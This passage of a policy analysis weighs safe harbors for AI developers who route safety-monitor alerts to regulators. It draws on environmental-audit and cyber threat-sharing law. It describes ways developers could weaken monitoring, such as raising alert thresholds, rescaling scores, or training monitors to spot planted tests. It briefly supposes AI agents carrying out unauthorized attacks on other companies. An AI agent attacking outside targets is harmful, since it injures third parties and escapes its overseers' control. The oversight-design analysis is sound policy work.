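Auditing rose slightly more in states without a protection law than in states with one, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Of the managers who knew their state had such a law, 62 percent said it had no impact on their audit program and 27 percent said the impact was minor.

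Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which opposed the laws and paid for the survey. But the agency didn't write the questions or conduct the interviews. A larger weakness is that only 41 percent of the plants approached took part, and a manager whose plant avoided audits may have been less willing to discuss them.

Among plants that didn't audit, 47 percent of those in states with audit laws said a very important reason was that regulators might obtain the report and use it against them, compared with 36 percent in states with milder policies. These groups were small, since only about a fifth of the plants didn't audit, but the laws evidently hadn't removed this fear. A state can't promise immunity from federal enforcement, so a cautious lawyer might have had little faith in its audit law.

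Stoner and Miller add that the EPA had rarely used audits in enforcement. If so, the laws removed a risk that was already small, and their failure to increase auditing is weaker evidence about AI monitors, whose alerts already appear in lawsuits.

The survey couldn't separate the effects of audits or audit laws from other differences between companies that choose to audit and those that don't. Khanna and Diah (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, later used statistical models to address this problem. They studied plants owned by large companies in the S&P 500 and jointly modeled each plant's decision to audit and its compliance with the Clean Air Act. State privilege and immunity laws had no statistically significant effect on auditing. Plants were more likely to audit if their companies had faced inspections or a stronger threat of liability for contaminated sites.

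Khanna and Diah also found that plants that audited complied better, but plants in states with audit privilege complied worse. Immunity had no significant effect on compliance. Privilege may have let companies learn of violations and leave them unfixed, since nobody could use the audit to prove what they had known.

*Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) followed Michigan manufacturing plants under hazardous waste rules and found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance. Larger plants and those under stricter rules audited more, while plants with poor compliance records audited less. The study can't show whether legal protection affects auditing, because all the plants were in the same state. But it suggests that a voluntary system will tend to miss the companies a regulator most needs to hear about.

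The Michigan Legislature's *Natural Resources and Environmental Protection Act* (1994) defines a protected audit as "a voluntary and internal evaluation". If an AI law used that wording and required developers to run certain monitors, those monitors would have no protection. Federal aviation law avoids this problem by keeping some safety data confidential even when airlines must collect it.

### Immunity, inspections and disclosure

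Protection has a somewhat better record at getting companies to report what they already know. Short and Toffel's *Turning Themselves In* examined which plants disclosed violations to the EPA under its Audit Policy, and found some evidence that state immunity laws increased disclosure, but none that privilege did. Plants were also more likely to disclose if they were large, if inspectors had recently visited, or if the EPA had singled out their industry for attention.

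A law that makes companies more willing to report violations already in their files may not make them look for new ones. When alerts go straight to regulators, companies no longer decide whether to disclose them. The survey and Khanna and Diah's study are therefore more relevant to routed alerts than evidence about disclosure is.

Stoner and Miller describe two EPA campaigns that combined leniency with a threat. In 1996 the agency wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offered them reduced penalties for violations they found and corrected, and told them that inspections would begin the next year. Twelve disclosed violations and paid no penalty. In Missouri, most rock-crushing companies had never performed required emissions tests. The EPA gave them three months to come forward, and 45 companies reported violations at 70 plants. They paid about $20,000 each on average. A company that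 did not come forward later settled for about $400,000.

The Missouri companies had a reason to start testing because the consequences of coming forward were much lighter than those of staying ignorant. Inspectors also knew which plants to check, because failing to test a plant was itself a violation. An AI regulator could copy this approach only if it could identify developers with missing monitors, so it would need a list of required monitors and the power to inspect.

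*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) also found that regulators inspected plants less often after the plants disclosed violations, particularly those with good records, and that the plants' compliance improved. The EPA had never promised fewer inspections. A regulator could similarly inspect an AI developer less often if its monitoring was good, but automatic alerts wouldn't show whether it was, because a careless developer's software would send them too.

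### Automated sharing of cyber threats

In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security began running Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that resembles external routing with legal protection. It lets companies and agencies send one another machine-readable signs of a cyberattack, such as an unusual pattern of network traffic, in real time. Joining is voluntary and free.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects participating companies from liability for sharing information. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) lists several other protections. Sharing doesn't break antitrust law or give up attorney-client privilege, the government must treat commercial information as confidential, and the Act overrides conflicting state laws. The Act also protects monitoring itself by making clear that companies may lawfully monitor their networks.

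Participation still fell sharply. The table uses figures from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
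| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The legal protections were in force throughout, so losing them can't have caused the fall. The inspector general blames poor outreach by the agency that runs the system. Much of the 2022 drop in volume came from one federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators and then stopped. The 2024 recovery came mostly from one private cybersecurity company. Without it, the total would have been below 2.3 million.

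Immunity was evidently not enough to keep participants, even though the information mostly concerned outside attackers and revealed little about the sender's own failings. An alert that a developer's own agent broke into another company is much more embarrassing. But these figures don't show that immunity is useless, because some companies may have moved to commercial services. Brown also says that organizations have shared more overall since 2015, often relying on the Act, though she gives no figures and her law firm advises companies on such matters.

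The Act has also become unreliable. It lapsed during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 and again in early 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Congress restored it retroactively in February. A stopgap measure now keeps the protections in place until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns.

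A developer considering a new monitor has to think about lawsuits several years away, so protection that Congress renews for a few months at a time may have little effect on its decision. The lapses could also provide better evidence than the yearly totals. If companies shared much less during those weeks and resumed when the protection returned, that would suggest immunity matters, but the inspector general's figures stop in 2024.

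The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) combines a duty to report with stronger protection. It bars suits over the filing of a report and exempts reports from public-records requests. It also keeps reports, and documents written solely to prepare them, out of evidence. Regulators generally can't base enforcement on information obtained solely through a report. But courts can still use a company's ordinary logs, and a regulator that learns of the incident from a customer can still act.

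As of October 1, 2026, these duties had not taken effect. The final rule was under White House review and likely to take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. These reports cover incidents that people have already recognized, so the Act does not protect raw alerts. Developers would need a new law to get the same protection for their alerts.

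### Proposals for AI

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. It distinguishes between systems meant to help an industry learn from its mistakes and systems meant to hold companies responsible. Few systems try to do both, because a company that expects a fine won't volunteer a report. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for companies and another that lets citizens report harm and prompt a regulator to investigate.

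A citizen channel would also help with missing monitors, because its reports don't depend on the developer's thresholds. If users reported 40 episodes of a certain kind and the developer's monitors had flagged two, the regulator would know to check how the developer monitors for them. The channel would work less well for agents that a developer runs internally, because no user sees what they do.

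Alerts could also go to a body with no power to punish. In November 2026, House Republicans introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says that the board could neither regulate nor enforce rules, and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. The board would take up a few grave incidents by majority vote, so it couldn't process thousands of alerts, but a body that did could also be kept separate from enforcement. The board would sit inside the federal cybersecurity agency, and companies might wonder how well it would keep their information from other officials.

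Developers could instead share alerts among themselves under a contract, without waiting for Congress. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a plaintiff or prosecutor could still demand the shared alerts. Such arrangements can also depend heavily on statutes. In the Treasury Department's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, for example, companies and agencies cooperate to find and patch software vulnerabilities. Industry groups told House leaders in July that a lapse of the 2015 Act would endanger the clearinghouse, Federal News Network reports.

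Outside auditors who check a developer's monitors also need protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection shouldn't create a gap in liability. Auditors could then examine a developer more safely, and the developer would still be responsible for what they found.

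Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit assurance and recommend the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. For now, a safe harbor for developers that monitor properly would therefore rest partly on the developers' own account of their monitoring.

### Changing what the regulator receives

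Lawmakers can also reduce the cost of routing alerts to the regulator by having developers send less. The table compares some designs using the worked example, in which 100 sessions in a million are bad. The developer chooses the alert threshold that suits it best, and the last column shows how much the monitor earns the developer before fixed running costs.

| Design | Bad sessions caught | Real cases sent | False alarms sent | Value of monitor |
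|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert routed | 55 | 55 | 2,000 | $1.7 million |
| Every alert routed, with a safe harbor (K = 0) | 67 | 67 | 5,000 | $5.4 million |
| Only reviewed and confirmed alerts routed | 74 | 74 | 0 | $2.5 million |
| Only scores above 3 routed | 83 | 50 | 1,350 | $4.0 million |

The last row uses two thresholds. The developer reviews every session that scores above 2.04, as it did before routing, but its software sends the regulator only those above 3. The regulator receives 5 fewer real cases than if the developer had to route every alert, while the developer catches 28 more. This works because alerts between 2.04 and 3 place no extra burden on the developer.

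The regulator would have to choose the second threshold carefully. If it chose 2.5, the developer would do best to review sessions scoring just below 2.5 and ignore those scoring from 2.5 to 2.88, where the cost of routing exceeds the value of an alert. The developer could also adjust its classifier to give the same sessions lower scores. Requiring it to send the highest-scoring 1,400 sessions per million would prevent that, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order. But under such a quota, as under U.S. Bank's caps, the number of alerts would not rise in a quarter when the developer's agents became far more dangerous.

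The regulator gets the cleanest reports when the company reviews alerts before sending them. But the table is based on the assumption that reviewers always judge correctly and honestly, and the FAA's managers at Dallas-Fort Worth did not. Someone outside the company would have to recheck some of the alerts it dismissed.

Picking those alerts at random would be inefficient. Suppose the developer wrongly dismisses 20 of its 74 real cases, along with about 9,600 false alarms. An auditor who rechecks 200 dismissed alerts at random will probably find none of the 20. If the 20 are typical of the real cases, about 8 of them have scores above 3.5, as do only about 230 of the false alarms. An auditor who draws the 200 from that higher-scoring group will find about 7 of the 8.

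Reporting only aggregate counts would expose the developer least. Each month, the developer would tell the regulator how many alerts its monitors raised and how many proved real, without describing any case, much as airlines share trends in flight data. The regulator would get no early warning of an attack, and a developer that raised its alert threshold would appear safer. The regulator could correct for a raised threshold by asking how many sessions fell in each range of scores. If the developer raised its threshold from 2.04 to 2.88, its alerts would drop by about 90 percent, but the number of sessions scoring above 2 would stay at about 22,800.

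None of these designs stops a developer from dropping a monitor, so they also need a minimum standard. The regulator could require monitors for certain dangers and test them with planted examples, which would also limit how high the developer could set the threshold. To catch 80 percent of examples that resemble the bad sessions, the developer would need a threshold of about 2.16 or lower. At 2.88, it would catch only about 55 of 100, a shortfall too large to attribute to chance.

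A safe harbor affects whether a developer can afford to meet that standard. At a threshold of 2.16, the monitor raises about 15,500 false alarms a quarter. If the developer must send every alert to the regulator without a safe harbor, it loses about $700,000 a quarter on the monitor, even before fixed costs, so it will look for ways to avoid the requirement. With the safe harbor, the same monitor earns it $4.1 million. The safe harbor therefore removes most of the developer's reason to resist the standard, which determines how closely it monitors.

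Developers could still train a monitor to recognize the planted examples and little else, so testers would have to change the examples often and base some of them on real incidents at other companies. Tests also cover only known dangers, so developers would need some freedom to try new monitors without immediately having to send the regulator every alert. If a new monitor's alerts could stay inside the company for a six-month trial, unless someone was in danger, developers would lose most of the reason not to experiment. They might keep renaming old monitors as new ones, so the regulator would have to approve each trial.

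### Negligence, victims and deterrence

The strongest objections to safe harbors come from the people whom the monitored systems might hurt. A developer could receive the same warning every week, forward it to the regulator each time, do nothing about the problem and still claim protection. Protecting only developers who fix the problem would prevent this. The EPA requires companies to correct the violations they report, and a similar rule could give an AI developer 30 days to stop an agent from repeating an attack. If the developer missed that deadline, the regulator could use the earlier alerts to prove that the developer had known about the problem.

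Victims may also need the alerts as evidence. Under a broad privilege, like the ones some states created for environmental audits, Google might be able to keep the 38 alleged flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account out of court. A narrower rule would protect only the copy sent to the regulator and leave the company's own records open to plaintiffs. Sending alerts to the regulator would then add little to the risk the company already took by running a monitor. But it wouldn't reduce that risk, so lawyers who already advised against monitoring would have the same reason to advise against it.

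The narrow rule is probably better, because the case for special protection rests on the extra burden the government creates by demanding the alerts. Protecting developers from victims' claims goes beyond offsetting that burden. It would also have to increase monitoring a lot to justify the loss of evidence, and the research on environmental audits found no increase.

A safe harbor weakens deterrence more if it protects developers from penalties for the event itself than if it only stops regulators from using the alert. Suppose better controls would cost a developer $2 million and prevent ten unauthorized attacks. Without them, the developer expects to pay $3 million in fines, because the victims will report the attacks to regulators. It will therefore buy the controls. If sending alerts to regulators made it immune from fines for the attacks, it would save $2 million by not buying the controls.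 If regulators only had to ignore the alerts, they could still impose fines based on the victims' reports, and the developer would still buy the controls.

Regulators can't easily ignore what they have read. An official who has seen an alert knows which company to question and which logs to request, and may later find it hard to prove that a case began with a victim's complaint. Limits on the use of alerts would be more credible if the alerts went to a separate office and enforcement staff couldn't see them. That office would sometimes learn of an attack in progress, so the law would have to let it warn the target and order the developer to stop the agent. Such an order could cost the developer far more than a fine, especially if it delayed a release, and no safe harbor could remove that cost without leaving the target in danger.
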